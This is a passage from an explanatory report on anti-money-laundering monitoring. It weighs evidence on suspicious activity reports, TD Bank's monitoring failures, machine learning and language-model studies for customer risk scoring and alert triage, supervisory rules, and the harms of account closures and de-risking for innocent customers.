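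The figures FinCEN does publish are hard to interpret. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 4.8 million SARs filed that year and 2,795 convicted FBI suspects with some link to a SAR or a currency report. Dividing the second number by the first wouldn't give the share of SARs that were correct, because several reports can concern one person, trials take years, and other agencies also use the reports. FinCEN also reports that about 90% of the users it surveyed find the data valuable. But GAO found that only 2–10% of those invited answered FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022, and people who find the data useful may be more likely to reply.

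A bank that files 1,000 SARs generally can't give its model data on which ones were right. It may know which ones led to a police enquiry (a median of 4% in the Bank Policy Institute's survey), but hearing nothing doesn't mean that a report was wrong. In March 2025, IRS-CI, the criminal investigation arm of the US tax agency, started a programme to give banks more feedback (Bramwell, 2026, *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*).

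### How useful are the reports to tax investigators?

IRS-CI is one of the few agencies that record how their cases begin. Both sides of the argument over whether SARs are worth the effort use its figures for fiscal year 2025, which appear in the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. In about 88.6% of the investigations it opened, the main suspect was the subject of some BSA filing, and in 79.7% the main suspect was the subject of a SAR. Only 11.7% of the investigations began with a BSA filing.

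In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the last figure as the share that began with a SAR. FinCEN confirms that the 11.7% covers all types of filing. SARs account for 89.3% of those filings, so the share that began with a SAR is about 10.4%. The mistake is small and doesn't affect his argument.

The high and low figures are compatible because they measure different things. For example, an investigator following up a tip from a former employee may search the database and find that a bank reported the suspect two years earlier. That case counts toward the 797 but not toward the 104 that began with a SAR.

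Guy Ficco, the head of IRS-CI, says the filings are "often the first signal that something isn't right" and help investigators build cases. Anthony concludes that most of them help only after the authorities have noticed a crime, so investigators should have to get a warrant for the information. Anthony has the better evidence on how cases begin, since about 88% of them didn't begin with a filing. But a filing can also help later by revealing an account the investigator didn't know about, and she can't easily get a warrant for records she doesn't know exist. The authorities can already ask banks to search for a suspect's accounts, as they did for 6,883 people and organisations in 2025, but only in cases of suspected terrorism or money laundering, and many of IRS-CI's cases are about tax.

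The 79.7% of suspects with a SAR is not a measure of the banks' recall, because it leaves out criminals whom nobody investigates and counts a SAR from any institution, whatever it was about. The figure also doesn't distinguish SARs filed before an investigation began from those filed after. U.S. Bank, for instance, filed its report on Scott Tucker, who ran an illegal lending business, only after prosecutors had subpoenaed the bank.

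### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, is the clearest public example of how much a bank can miss. It pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to violate the Bank Secrecy Act and launder money. According to the Justice Department's charges in *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), its automated monitoring left out 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion between January 2018 and April 2024, which was 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. These included all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (a network for payments such as wages and bills), most cheques, and transfers between accounts at the bank.

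TD didn't necessarily miss 92% of its launderers. The unmonitored transactions were a mix of higher and lower risk, and many must have been ordinary wages and bills. They averaged about $1,250, compared with about $5,000 for the monitored ones. Someone who laundered money through both monitored and unmonitored types of transaction could still set off an alert, and employees could report suspicious customers. But the software had a recall of zero for launderers who used only the unmonitored types.

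Even the 8% that TD did monitor had large gaps. In about 2011, the bank switched off several rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them, and left them off until late 2022. Two laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars while the rules were off. One of them, run by Da Ying Sze, sometimes deposited over $1 million in cash in a day. Another group used shell companies with the same signatories, and TD didn't report it until the police alerted the bank. By then the group had moved nearly $120 million in 13 months.

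A list of TD's products and the rules that covered each one would have exposed the payment types missing from its monitoring. Threshold sampling would not have revealed them, because they had no thresholds to sample below, and from 2018 to 2022 TD tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 rules. A back-test would not have revealed them either, and a model trained on TD's alerts would have had few examples of laundering by cheque or domestic transfer to learn from. TD's employees had noticed the gap, and they proposed monitoring domestic transfers in 2012, 2019 and 2020 without success.

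TD is an extreme case, and its figures can't be applied to other banks. Its launderers also weren't a random sample. Sze had tried to launder money through many institutions, and he told investigators that he chose TD for most of it because its procedures were by far the most permissive. A bank with a large gap in its monitoring may therefore attract the customers its system misses.

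## How much does machine learning improve the scores and the alerts?

Where a bank has records of the activity it is looking for, a machine learning model can usually rank customers and alerts better than hand-set rules do. It is hard to say how much better, because almost every study measures the improvement against the bank's own ratings or reports. Machine learning can't close a gap like TD Bank's, where those records were missing.

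### Learning weights from experts' choices

An early method was meant to improve the expert judgement behind a scorecard, not replace it. Experts struggle to put a number on a customer's risk, and two investigators may mean different things by "high". They find it easier to pick the riskiest of several customers. While working at EY, Huang and Perez used these choices to build a scoring model for a large financial institution, described in *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring* (2018).

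The study used 188 invented customers, each described by 24 facts, with the combinations chosen so that a small number of profiles would teach the model as much as possible. A questionnaire divided the customers into 47 groups of four, and an expert picked the most and least risky in each group. Those two choices settle five of the six comparisons within a group, all except which of the middle two is riskier. Further questionnaires used different groups so that the experts compared as many different pairs as possible.

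Each customer got +1 for being picked as the riskiest, −1 for the least risky and 0 otherwise, and Huang and Perez averaged these results over the questionnaires. To turn the average into a score, suppose a customer is riskier than a share *q* of all the profiles. She is the riskiest of four if the other three are all less risky, which has a probability of *q*³. She is the least risky with a probability of (1 − *q*)³. Her expected average is therefore

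*q*³ − (1 − *q*)³

For a customer riskier than 80% of the others, this is 0.512 − 0.008 = 0.504, so a customer whose average is about 0.5 belongs near the 80th percentile. The calculation assumes that the experts share one true ranking and never make mistakes, which Huang and Perez acknowledge is unrealistic.

They fitted a logistic regression to the scores and tested it on 52 more invented customers whom the same experts had judged. It classified 89% of them correctly, with about six errors, and its AUC was 0.93. This is good evidence that fewer than 200 profiles are enough to copy a team's judgement, but not that the judgement was right, because the experts supplied both the training and the test answers.

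In a second test, analysts reviewed 4,000 real customers who had triggered a monitoring rule, including the 1,500 the model ranked as riskiest. They escalated 28 of those 1,500 and 3 of the other 2,500. The model's picks were escalated 2.4 times as often as a random selection from the 4,000 would have been. Huang and Perez report a 15.5-fold improvement because they compare the picks with the 2,500 customers the model ranked lower. That figure depends on only three escalations in the lower group, and three more would have reduced it to about 8. Analysts dismissed 98% of the model's picks.

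### Looking for unusual customers

A bank with no labels can look for unusual customers. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study of 819,990 Brazilian export firms in which a neural network compressed each firm's figures into three numbers, then reconstructed the figures from those numbers. Reconstruction is more accurate for firms that follow common patterns, so the researchers treated a large error as a sign of risk and identified 20 high-risk firms.

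In another study, an algorithm sorted about 2.4 million customers of a financial institution into seven groups by the similarity of their transactions. The researchers then had to decide which groups looked like laundering, and they designated two as risky, one with many small transactions and one with older accounts and larger transactions.

Studies like these rarely measure accuracy, because they have no labels to measure it against. Jensen and Iosifidis see some evidence that models trained on labels do better, but consider the literature too small and varied for a firm conclusion.

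### Two studies of Scotiabank's synthetic customers

The best public comparison of methods for rating customers uses a synthetic dataset that the Canadian bank Scotiabank prepared for a University of Toronto competition in 2023–24. The dataset contains 195,789 customers and about 787,000 cash, email and wire transactions. It lists each customer's age, gender, occupation and years with the bank, and labels 2.82% of them, or about 5,500, as high risk. The label represents the bank's rating, not whether anyone laundered money or whether the bank filed a report.

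*Anti-Money Laundering Machine Learning Pipelines* (Namdar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that came second. The team's first attempt, a single decision tree using only the facts about the customer, was 95.8% accurate, but rating everyone low risk would have been 97.2% accurate. The tree's AUC was only 0.59.

Their final model used boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its AUC was 0.870 with only customers' personal details, and adding summaries of their transactions raised it to 0.962. This improvement supports the case for dynamic ratings, though it shows only that behaviour helps to predict the bank's rating.

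The study also reports a precision of 91.5% and a recall of 91.0%, which would be extraordinary at a real bank. But the reported accuracy of 91.3% is possible alongside those two figures only if about half the test customers were high risk. At the true share of 2.82%, the accuracy would have been about 99.5%. The figures imply that the model flagged about 8.4% of the low-rated customers. Among all customers, its precision would therefore be

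(0.0282 × 0.910) / (0.0282 × 0.910 + 0.9718 × 0.084) ≈ 24%

So about three in four of the customers it flagged would have a low rating from the bank.

*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to test whether a language model can rate customers without labelled examples. In this system, ordinary code first checks for eight red flags based on guidance from FINTRAC, Canada's financial intelligence agency. One flag is two or more cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000. Another is receiving email transfers from enough different senders to rank in the top 5% of customers who receive such transfers.

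The code then writes a short case file with the customer's occupation, age, years with the bank, transaction totals and red flags. It passes the file to Jev, a language model that outputs the probability that the answer to a yes/no question is "yes". One question is whether the customer's occupation in itself makes her a high risk, and the other is whether she is a high risk overall. The score is the product of the two probabilities, so 40% and 50% give a score of 0.20. The score ranks customers but is not a probability of laundering.

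The same red flag can indicate different levels of risk for different customers, and the language model is supposed to account for this. Two of the synthetic customers had the same single flag, for a wire transfer to or from abroad. One was a teacher who had received a small sum, and the other was unemployed and sent out five times as much money as came in. Counting red flags would give them the same score, but JevRisk scored the teacher 0.002 and the unemployed customer 0.041, in line with the bank's ratings.

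Yang and colleagues compared JevRisk with other methods, including an isolation forest, which scores how unusual a customer's activity is, and TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from small tables of data. They estimated how many of the high-rated customers a bank would find if it reviewed the top 5% of each ranking. The precision column follows from those estimates.

| Method | Labelled customers used | AUC | High-rated customers found in top 5% | Precision in top 5% |
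|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Counting red flags | 0 | 0.830 | 37.7% | 21% |
| Isolation forest | 0 | 0.898 | 46.4% | 26% |
| JevRisk | 0 | 0.923 | 49.3% | 28% |
| Boosted trees | 1,000 | 0.906 | 51.4% | 29% |
| TabPFN | 1,000 | 0.923 | 63.6% | 36% |
| Logistic regression | 38,712 | 0.949 | 73.6% | 42% |
| Boosted trees | 38,712 | 0.957 | 76.2% | 43% |

Suppose the bank has 10,000 customers, of whom 282 have a high rating, and it reviews 500. JevRisk puts 139 of the 282 (49.3%) among the 500, so its precision is 139 / 500, or about 28%. Counting red flags finds 106, for a precision of 21%, and the best boosted trees find 215, for 43%. A perfect ranking would reach only 56%, because only 282 customers have a high rating.

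JevRisk is clearly better than counting red flags, and Yang and colleagues put the cost of rating all 195,789 customers at about $9. They claim it matches models trained on about a thousand labels, but that holds only for the AUC, which measures the whole ranking. A bank reviews the top of the list, where TabPFN with 1,000 labels finds 63.6% of the high-rated customers and JevRisk finds 49.3%. The difference between JevRisk and the isolation forest at the top of the list is small enough to be due to chance.

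The table also suggests that a bank with enough labels doesn't need a complicated model. Logistic regression, in effect a scorecard with learned weights, does almost as well as boosted trees. Most of the improvement seems to come from using more information and learning the weights from data.

Counting red flags is also a weak baseline, since most banks' scorecards take more into account. When Yang and colleagues averaged each customer's rank on the red-flag count with their rank on Jev's answer about their occupation, the AUC rose from 0.830 to 0.902. This simple combination gives more than half of the best model's improvement over counting flags.

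### Predicting the rating or finding the launderer?

Jev's answer about the customer's occupation has an AUC of 0.840 on its own, slightly better than the count of all eight red flags. Jev has the whole case file, so its answer may also reflect some of the customer's activity. It is not very surprising that occupation helps predict a bank's rating, because banks give points for it, and a language model has presumably learned from its training text which jobs compliance departments distrust. It would be much more surprising if occupation identified launderers this well, since most people in any occupation are honest.

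Removing the red flags from the case file lowered JevRisk's AUC only from 0.923 to 0.911. Either the regulator's indicators add little to a plain summary of the account, or the label doesn't depend on them much. The data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows which of these synthetic customers would have laundered money.

Yang and colleagues also tested the system on loans, where the label is whether the borrower actually had trouble paying. Its AUC fell to 0.628 for the lender Home Credit and 0.651 for Lending Club, while boosted trees trained on all the available labels reached 0.720 and 0.678. The change of label can't account for the whole drop, because predicting default is a different task and the researchers left out credit scores that a lender would normally use. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that an AUC of 0.92 for predicting ratings would carry over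 to predicting crimes.

The isolation forest's score dropped even more, from 0.898 on the bank data to 0.556 and 0.544 on the loans. Its high score on the bank data suggests that many of the synthetic high-risk customers have unusual activity. About half of the active customers have three transactions or fewer, so it doesn't take much activity to stand out. A real launderer who tries to look ordinary would be harder to find.

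A model that predicts ratings still has good uses. A small bank, or one entering a new market, could use a system like JevRisk for a reasonable first ranking before it has its own labels. Yang and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. A larger bank could look for customers whose rating differs sharply from the model's prediction, and might find errors like the misread occupations that McKinsey described. A human would have to decide in each case whether the model or the rating was wrong.

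The Scotiabank data also can't show how long a model stays accurate. The transactions have no dates, so Yang and colleagues had to split the customers at random instead of training on earlier activity and testing on later. A random split hides any loss of accuracy as customers change their habits or launderers adapt.

### Re-ranking alerts

Research on alerts comes closer to actual suspicion of crime, because the usual label is whether the bank filed a SAR. The most cautious way to use machine learning here is a triage model. The bank's rules keep raising alerts, and the model estimates how likely each one is to lead to a SAR. The bank can then show analysts the most suspicious alerts first, or drop those with the lowest scores without a review.

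Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, tested a triage model on about half a million alerted transfers at one unnamed bank. Most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells the software they used to build the model. Fewer than 3% of the alerted accounts counted as suspicious, meaning they had taken part in a transfer that the bank included in a SAR. The researchers trained the model on the oldest 60% of the data and tested it on the most recent 30%, which is a fairer test than a random split.

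The model used about 100 facts about each account's history, such as how much money it had sent in the past week compared with the past two months. The researchers then added facts about the other accounts that each account dealt with. The final model removed 80% of the false alarms and kept over 90% of the suspicious cases.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts, of which 300 would lead to a SAR. If the model keeps 90% of those 300 and 20% of the other 9,700, analysts have 270 useful alerts and 1,940 false alarms to review. The number of alerts to review falls by 78%, and the share that are useful rises from 3% to 12.2%, although about seven in eight are still false alarms.

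The bank would also drop 30 alerts that would have led to a SAR. In the earlier invented example, reviewing an alert cost $50 and missing a real case cost $100,000 on average. Dropping 7,790 alerts would save the bank about $390,000, but missing 30 cases would cost it $3 million. With those costs, the bank should use the model only to rank the alerts. Dropping them would save money only if a missed case cost less than about $13,000. This may help explain why a bank might be reluctant to let such a model drop alerts, even if it trusted the results.

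A bank that drops alerts can estimate how many of them should have led to a SAR, because it knows which alerts it dropped. If analysts reviewed a random 1,000 of the 7,790 dropped alerts, they would expect to find about four that warranted a SAR. Finding 20 would be a clear sign that something had gone wrong.

Triage can't find anyone whom the rules miss. Eddin and colleagues say they aim to cut false alarms, not to discover new kinds of laundering. Their model was trained only on alerted transfers, so the problem of selective labels remains. The model can also reproduce the analysts' errors. If they have always dismissed a certain kind of alert too quickly, the model learns to give it a low score. If the bank then drops low-scoring alerts, no analyst will see them and notice the mistake.

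### The study at DNB

A model can also replace the rules and score transactions that never raised an alert. The best-known study of this kind is *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (2020) by Jullum and colleagues, who used data from DNB, Norway's largest bank. They trained boosted trees to predict which transactions the bank would report, so that investigators could start with the most suspicious ones. According to Eddin and colleagues, the model's AUC was 0.82.

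DNB had three kinds of transactions to train the model on: ordinary ones that nobody had investigated, alerts that investigators had dismissed, and cases the bank had reported. Researchers often leave out the dismissed alerts. The most useful finding, from Jullum and colleagues, is that this can make the model worse, and so can leaving out the ordinary transactions.

The garden centre in the earlier example shows why. A model trained only on reported and ordinary customers may learn that large cash deposits every few days are suspicious, because ordinary customers rarely make them. Its training data must also include dismissed alerts for it to learn that some businesses deposit a lot of cash in December for an innocent reason. But a model trained only on alerts has no data on ordinary transactions, which are most of what it must score if it replaces the rules.

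The study reports that the model did better than DNB's existing approach. Its AUC of 0.82 is well below the 0.96 on Scotiabank's synthetic customers, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the first measures how well a model predicts reports on real transactions and the second how well it predicts ratings of invented people. Eddin and colleagues mention another study on bank data, by Zhang and Trubey, in which the best model reached 0.74. Predicting what a real bank will report seems considerably harder than results from synthetic data suggest.

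### HSBC and Google

The most impressive figures from actual use come from HSBC, which worked with Google on a system that scores customers by their transactions and account data instead of relying on fixed rules. When Google launched the product commercially in 2023, it reported that HSBC had found two to four times as much suspicious activity with over 60% fewer alerts.

If an old system raised 1,000 alerts and 40 were useful, the new one would raise at most 400, of which 80 to 160 would be useful. The share of useful alerts would rise from 4% to at least 20–40%. Unlike triage, the new system would find suspicious customers whom the rules had missed, which is much more valuable than saving analysts' time.

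The figures come from the company selling the product and its best-known customer, and neither has published the data needed to check them. They also depend on how HSBC's investigators decided what was suspicious. An investigator who believes the new system is better, and has more time for each alert, may escalate a case she would have dismissed in the old queue. A fair test would mix alerts from both systems without telling investigators which system raised each one. Replacing badly tuned rules would also produce a larger gain than replacing good ones, so another bank shouldn't expect the same multiple.

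### Do networks help?

Launderers often work together and pass money between accounts, so it may help to look at whom a customer pays as well as how much. Eddin and colleagues measured how much this helps. Without information about other accounts, their triage model found close to 80% of the suspicious cases when it kept 20% of the false alarms. Adding the number of accounts each account dealt with, and the same counts for those accounts, raised this share by 11.6 percentage points.

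A more elaborate method measures how close an account is to known suspicious ones. A program starts from the account, follows payments at random from one account to the next, and stops if it reaches a suspicious one. It does this 50 times, and the more often it reaches a suspicious account, the higher the value it gives the starting account. Adding this value raised the share of cases found by 13.4 percentage points, or by 15.5 in combination with the simple counts.

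The elaborate method assumed that the bank knew by the next day which accounts were suspicious, but investigations take weeks. When the researchers assumed a seven-day delay and used the model's own guesses in place of the missing labels, the improvement shrank from 13.4 points to 6.4. With that delay, adding the method to the simple counts brought no benefit, and the researchers recommend leaving it out when labels arrive late. The headline result of over 90% doesn't depend on this method.

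The way the researchers labelled accounts may also make the network information look more useful than it is. If a SAR included a transfer, they marked both the sender and the receiver as suspicious on that day. Suspicious accounts therefore always came in connected pairs, even if one belonged to an innocent person, such as a landlord who received rent from a drug dealer.

Other results are mixed. Savage and colleagues, whose study Eddin and colleagues review, looked for groups of connected accounts in real data. They found over 80% of suspicious cases at a false-positive rate of 20%, about the same as the Feedzai model without network information. On Bitcoin transactions, Weber and colleagues found that an ordinary collection of decision trees did better than neural networks designed for graphs. A separate Bitcoin study found a modest gain from the random-walk method. The evidence supports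 adding simple facts about a customer's counterparties to a model, but it is weaker for expensive network models, especially since a bank can't follow money once it moves to another bank.

### Can language models investigate an alert?

Even when alerts are ranked well, someone still has to investigate each one, and banks increasingly consider using language models for this. In December 2026, Bretton AI published L1 AML Bench, a test of 14 leading models on 79 first-line investigations. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the cases, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 34%.

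To pass, a model had to correctly decide whether to escalate the case and write an accurate record that the bank could defend. On average, the models' decisions matched the human analysts' 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also met the standard for the record. So the record was inadequate in more than half of the cases where a model made the right decision. Better templates and instructions might fix some of these failures.

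The wrong decisions are harder to fix, because for 11 of the 14 models at least 70% of them were errors of judgement rather than mistakes in reading the data. Eight models dismissed suspicious cases more often than they escalated harmless ones. Dismissing a suspicious case is usually the worse mistake for a bank, because a second analyst will look at an escalated case, but a dismissed one may never be looked at again. Cases with ten or more counterparties had an average pass rate of only 13%, which is discouraging for the use of language models to untangle complicated networks.

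Every model failed the same 24 of the 79 cases. Those cases may be too hard for current models, or some of the official answers may be debatable. The benchmark treats the analysts' decisions as correct, although such decisions are partly subjective. Interpreting the 65% requires knowing how often two experienced analysts agree on the same cases. The models are far behind if analysts agree 95% of the time, but fairly close if they agree 75% of the time.

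The agreement rate also depends on the mix of cases. In a typical queue, where most alerts are false alarms, a program could agree with the analysts far more often just by dismissing every alert. A benchmark with more suspicious cases tests judgement better, but its agreement rate doesn't predict the rate in a bank's daily work. Small differences between the models also mean little, because three percentage points is only about two of the 79 cases.

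Bretton AI has an interest in the result because it sells investigation services to banks. In *AI-native managed services for AML*, Bretton offers to handle cases at half the price, with named human investigators "on the judgment calls". A finding that general-purpose models are poor at judgement helps to sell this service. The finding could still be right, and Bretton also has a reason to make AI look good, since it sells AI investigations.

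On another page, Bretton AI advertises that a financial technology firm using its system reduced escalations to senior analysts by about 95%. Escalations could have fallen because the system got better at clearing harmless cases or because it missed more suspicious ones, the more common error for most models in Bretton AI's benchmark. The firm could find out which by having senior analysts review a random sample of the cases the system closed.

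Language models seem to do much better at rating customers than at investigating them, but the two tasks are judged by different standards. JevRisk can get a good AUC by ranking riskier customers above safer ones, even if many of the scores are wrong. An investigator has to reach the right decision on a particular case and explain it.

### What supervisors want to know about a model

A bank can easily explain an alert that came from a fixed rule. It can tell an examiner, for example, that the customer deposited more than $40,000 in cash in a month. Eddin and colleagues argue that triage keeps this advantage because every alert still comes from a rule. That is true of the alerts analysts review, but an examiner is more likely to ask about the ones the bank dropped, and the bank can explain those only by pointing to the model's score.

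Banks often explain a model's scores with Shapley values, which divide a score among the facts that produced it. Suppose a model gives the average customer a score of 10. For one particular customer, including only the fact that she sends many wires raises the score to 30, including only her occupation raises it to 20, and including both raises it to 60. The wires add 20 points if they are included first and 40 if they are included second, so their Shapley value is the average, 30. Her occupation adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the 50-point difference between her score and the average customer's.

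Such an explanation describes the model's arithmetic exactly but can still mislead. Namdar and colleagues used Shapley values and found that the total number of wire transfers was the most important input to their model. But, as they point out, they had split occupation into a separate yes/no column for each of 250 jobs, which spread its importance across many columns and made each look small. An examiner who saw only the ranking might conclude that occupation hardly mattered, although Jev's judgement of occupation was one of the better single predictors on the same data.

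Every red flag in JevRisk's case file has a stated threshold, so an auditor can check the inputs, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Jev's judgement is not explained. That makes it hard to meet the EBA's condition that a bank understand the scoring software it buys. A bank could change one fact at a time and see how the score changes, but it couldn't produce a list of weights. It would also have to repeat its tests if the model's supplier released a new version that gave different answers.

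Logistic regression avoids most of these difficulties because its weights can be printed on a page. It was also nearly as accurate as boosted trees on the Scotiabank data, with an AUC of 0.949 compared with 0.957. A bank that wants to use a more complicated model should be able to show a larger gain than that on its own customers.

In the United States, a bank that replaces fixed rules with a learned model may take on more testing, because the model-risk guidance of April 2026 covers statistical models. The guidance is voluntary, so the pressure to test comes mainly from the risk of a penalty if something goes wrong. In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* describes the case as a warning to banks that don't oversee their monitoring technology properly or give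 their investigators enough authority. The warning applies to old rule-based software as much as to machine learning.

The European Union has gone further and set legal conditions for automated decisions. Article 76 of Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027, allows banks to use AI in their anti-money-laundering decisions. But a decision to refuse or end a customer relationship, or to change how closely the bank checks a customer, requires meaningful human intervention. The customer can also ask for an explanation of the decision and challenge it, unless it concerns a suspicious transaction report. A bank can let a model propose a high rating, but having an employee approve every proposal without reading it would hardly count as meaningful intervention.

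A Dutch court case concerned how far a supervisor can insist on traditional methods. The online bank bunq used data analysis, including comparisons between customers and their peers, to work out what was normal for new customers, instead of questioning them in detail about why they wanted an account. The Dutch central bank considered this inadequate and ordered it to change. In October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for such disputes, ruled largely in bunq's favour. It held that the law required a bank to know the purpose of the relationship but let the bank choose how to find this out, and that the central bank had not shown that bunq's method failed to do so.

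The ruling makes it harder for a Dutch supervisor to reject a model just because it is unfamiliar. It doesn't show that bunq's models found more launderers than a questionnaire would have, because the court only had to decide whether the central bank had proved a violation. The court also agreed with the central bank that bunq had not looked closely enough into where some politically exposed customers got their money, something a bank can seldom learn from the payments in their accounts.

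## What do scoring errors cost the customers?

Most innocent customers who trigger an alert probably never hear about it, because an analyst dismisses it at the first review. A wrongly high rating affects a customer for longer, because the bank keeps asking questions, watches the account more closely, and may eventually close it without giving a reason the customer can check.

### From a question to a closed account

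Suppose the restaurant owner in the earlier example is honest, and her bank rates her as high risk partly because she pays a supplier in a country with weak controls. The first harm is the time she spends answering the bank's questions about where her money comes from and what the foreign payments are for. She can answer from her invoices, but the bank asks again at every yearly review.

*Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), the Netherlands Court of Audit's report on checks by Dutch banks, describes how such cases can go on. Its examples are based on real cases but fictionalised to protect the people involved. In one, a restaurateur with a branch in Turkey has used the same bank for over 20 years and still has to explain transfers there, some of which he no longer can. In another, a mosque sends money to its umbrella organisation for a fundraising campaign. The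 volunteers on its board see the bank's letter a week late and miss the deadline, so the bank blocks the account for a month, and the board members pay the staff out of their own pockets.

The sums involved can be tiny. In a third example, a woman receives €153 in 14 payments and tells the bank that relatives sent it for an operation in Iraq. She then stops answering questions and sends no documents, so the bank closes her account and reports her. Prominent customers can be affected too. In another example, a bank refuses a politically exposed person (PEP) a loan to renovate his house because checks on PEPs cost too much. He and his partner must then declare the refusal whenever they apply for a loan.

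A refusal can also make a customer look riskier to the next bank. In one of the audit's examples, a church founded by Venezuelan migrants needs 18 months to open an account and pays for everything in cash until then. KPMG's *Onderzoek naar ervaren discriminatie van burgers bij de dienstverlening door banken* (2024), a study for the Dutch finance ministry, points out that banks treat cash as a sign of possible laundering.

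### Secret reports

A bank that files a SAR is not allowed to tell the customer. The rule protects investigations, since a launderer who learned of a report could move the money before the police looked for it. But it also prevents an innocent customer from answering the suspicion. The bank can ask the restaurant owner about her deposits, but it can't tell her that it has reported them, or that the report is why it is closing her account.

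SARs often lead banks to close accounts. GAO surveyed 406 American banks, including all 115 that operated near the Mexican border, about the years 2014 to 2016. The weighted response rate was 46.5%. Among border banks that closed accounts over laundering risk, an estimated 93% cited SARs as a reason. About 80% cited customers who hadn't answered questions adequately, and 68% cited the risk that a type of customer posed to the bank's reputation.

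GAO also interviewed 19 border banks. Three generally closed an account automatically after one to four SARs, depending on the bank. Such a rule treats each report as further evidence, but several reports can have the same innocent cause. For example, produce distributors often wire money to Mexican farmers, who may immediately withdraw it in cash to pay their workers. This resembles laundering but is normal in the trade. A bank that reports it after one harvest may do so again after the next, but the second report adds no new information about the customer, and the bank is unlikely to learn that its suspicion was wrong.

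### How many accounts do banks close?

An estimated 80% of the border banks, give or take 11 percentage points, closed accounts over laundering risk in those three years. Over 70% closed the accounts of cash-intensive small businesses, such as restaurants. But in these percentages, a bank that closed one account counts the same as one that closed thousands. The banks that gave GAO figures for 2016 had closed 5,396 personal and 901 business accounts in the border region. Two very large banks made most of the closures reported nationwide, and they closed less than 0.5% of their accounts.

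Many of these closures may have been correct. De-risking means refusing or closing whole groups of accounts instead of managing the risk of each customer, and GAO doesn't count a closure as de-risking if the bank had credible evidence of suspicious activity. An estimated 80% of border banks limited or refused accounts for high-risk customers because those customers drew more attention from regulators, which is a better sign of de-risking than the closures are.

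In 2016/17, UK banks ended 45,091 customer relationships mainly because of financial crime. In 2024/25 they ended 453,230, according to *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms. This tenfold rise could reflect more crime, better detection or more caution. The figures include customers who did commit fraud, and they don't show how many closures were mistakes. If 5% were mistakes, banks would have wrongly ended over 22,000 relationships in 2024/25.

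For *UK Payment Accounts* (2023), the FCA asked 34 firms how often they refuse, suspend and close accounts. The table shows the range for the middle half of the firms in the year to June 2023 and includes decisions made for any reason. Basic accounts are free accounts without an overdraft, for people who can't get an ordinary account.

| Type of account | Applications refused | Accounts suspended | Accounts closed |
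|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Personal | 0.1–6.7% | 0.1–2.3% | 0.2–3.4% |
| Business | 0.2–11.4% | 0.05–1.8% | 1–6.9% |
| Basic | 1–35.7% | 0.03–1.8% | 0.4–1.8% |

Inactive accounts and financial crime were by far the most common reasons. The FCA tried to find out more, but the firms' records were often too poor. Many firms couldn't say how many customers from a particular business sector they had turned away, and some recorded the reason for a large share of decisions as "other", according to the FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024). A firm with such records can't tell whether its policy affects one group more than another. The case files did show that firms sometimes refused customers because of a general concern about a group or the cost of enhanced checks.

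### Who loses access?

According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* (2023), the US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking lists the most affected groups as smaller money transmitters, charities working in high-risk countries, and foreign banks that send few payments through American ones. The law firm Orrick (2023) notes that immigrants often use these transmitters to send money home. A bank that closes one transmitter's account can therefore cut off many people who were never its customers and don't appear in its figures.

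When many banks refuse the same customers, those customers can also lose access to banking altogether. Nearly all banks turned away Somali-American money transmitters, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal, though each bank may have had a defensible reason.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) issued an opinion on de-risking in January 2022. It later found that de-risking had not changed much, but that after Russia invaded Ukraine it had grown for some customers, including Ukrainian refugees and people with links to Russia (EBA report, summarised in Vixio's *Increased Awareness Fails To Quash EU’s De-Risking Practices, EBA Finds*).

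### How a neutral score can burden one group

A scorecard can treat people differently by origin even if it doesn't include nationality or ethnicity. The geography group covers personal ties to a country, so a customer's birthplace or family can add points. Charity work can count under customer type, and again under geography if the money goes to a country at war. If the restaurant owner bought from a local supplier and got 1 point for geography instead of 3, her score would fall from 3.5 to 3.0, making her a medium risk.

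Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers with family in a high-risk country and 9,000 without. It gives a high rating to anyone who regularly sends money to such a country, which includes 300 of the customers with family there and 90 of the others. Customers with family there make up 10% of the bank's customers but 77% of those with a high rating. If these transfers are unrelated to laundering, an innocent customer with family there has a 30% chance of a high rating, compared with 1% for other innocent customers, and the rating doesn't help the bank find launderers.

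The burden remains even if the factor does predict laundering. Suppose 1% of the people who send such transfers launder money, ten times the share among other customers. The rule now helps the bank find launderers, but 297 of the 300 high-rated customers in the first group are still innocent. Asking all 300 about a transfer once a year may be reasonable if it finds three launderers, but closing all their accounts is much harder to defend.

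Monitoring can have the same effect. A mosque collects far more in Ramadan than in other months. Comparing deposits with those of the same month a year earlier could clear the garden centre, but it works less well for the mosque because Ramadan starts about 11 days earlier each year.

### Evidence from the Netherlands and the UK

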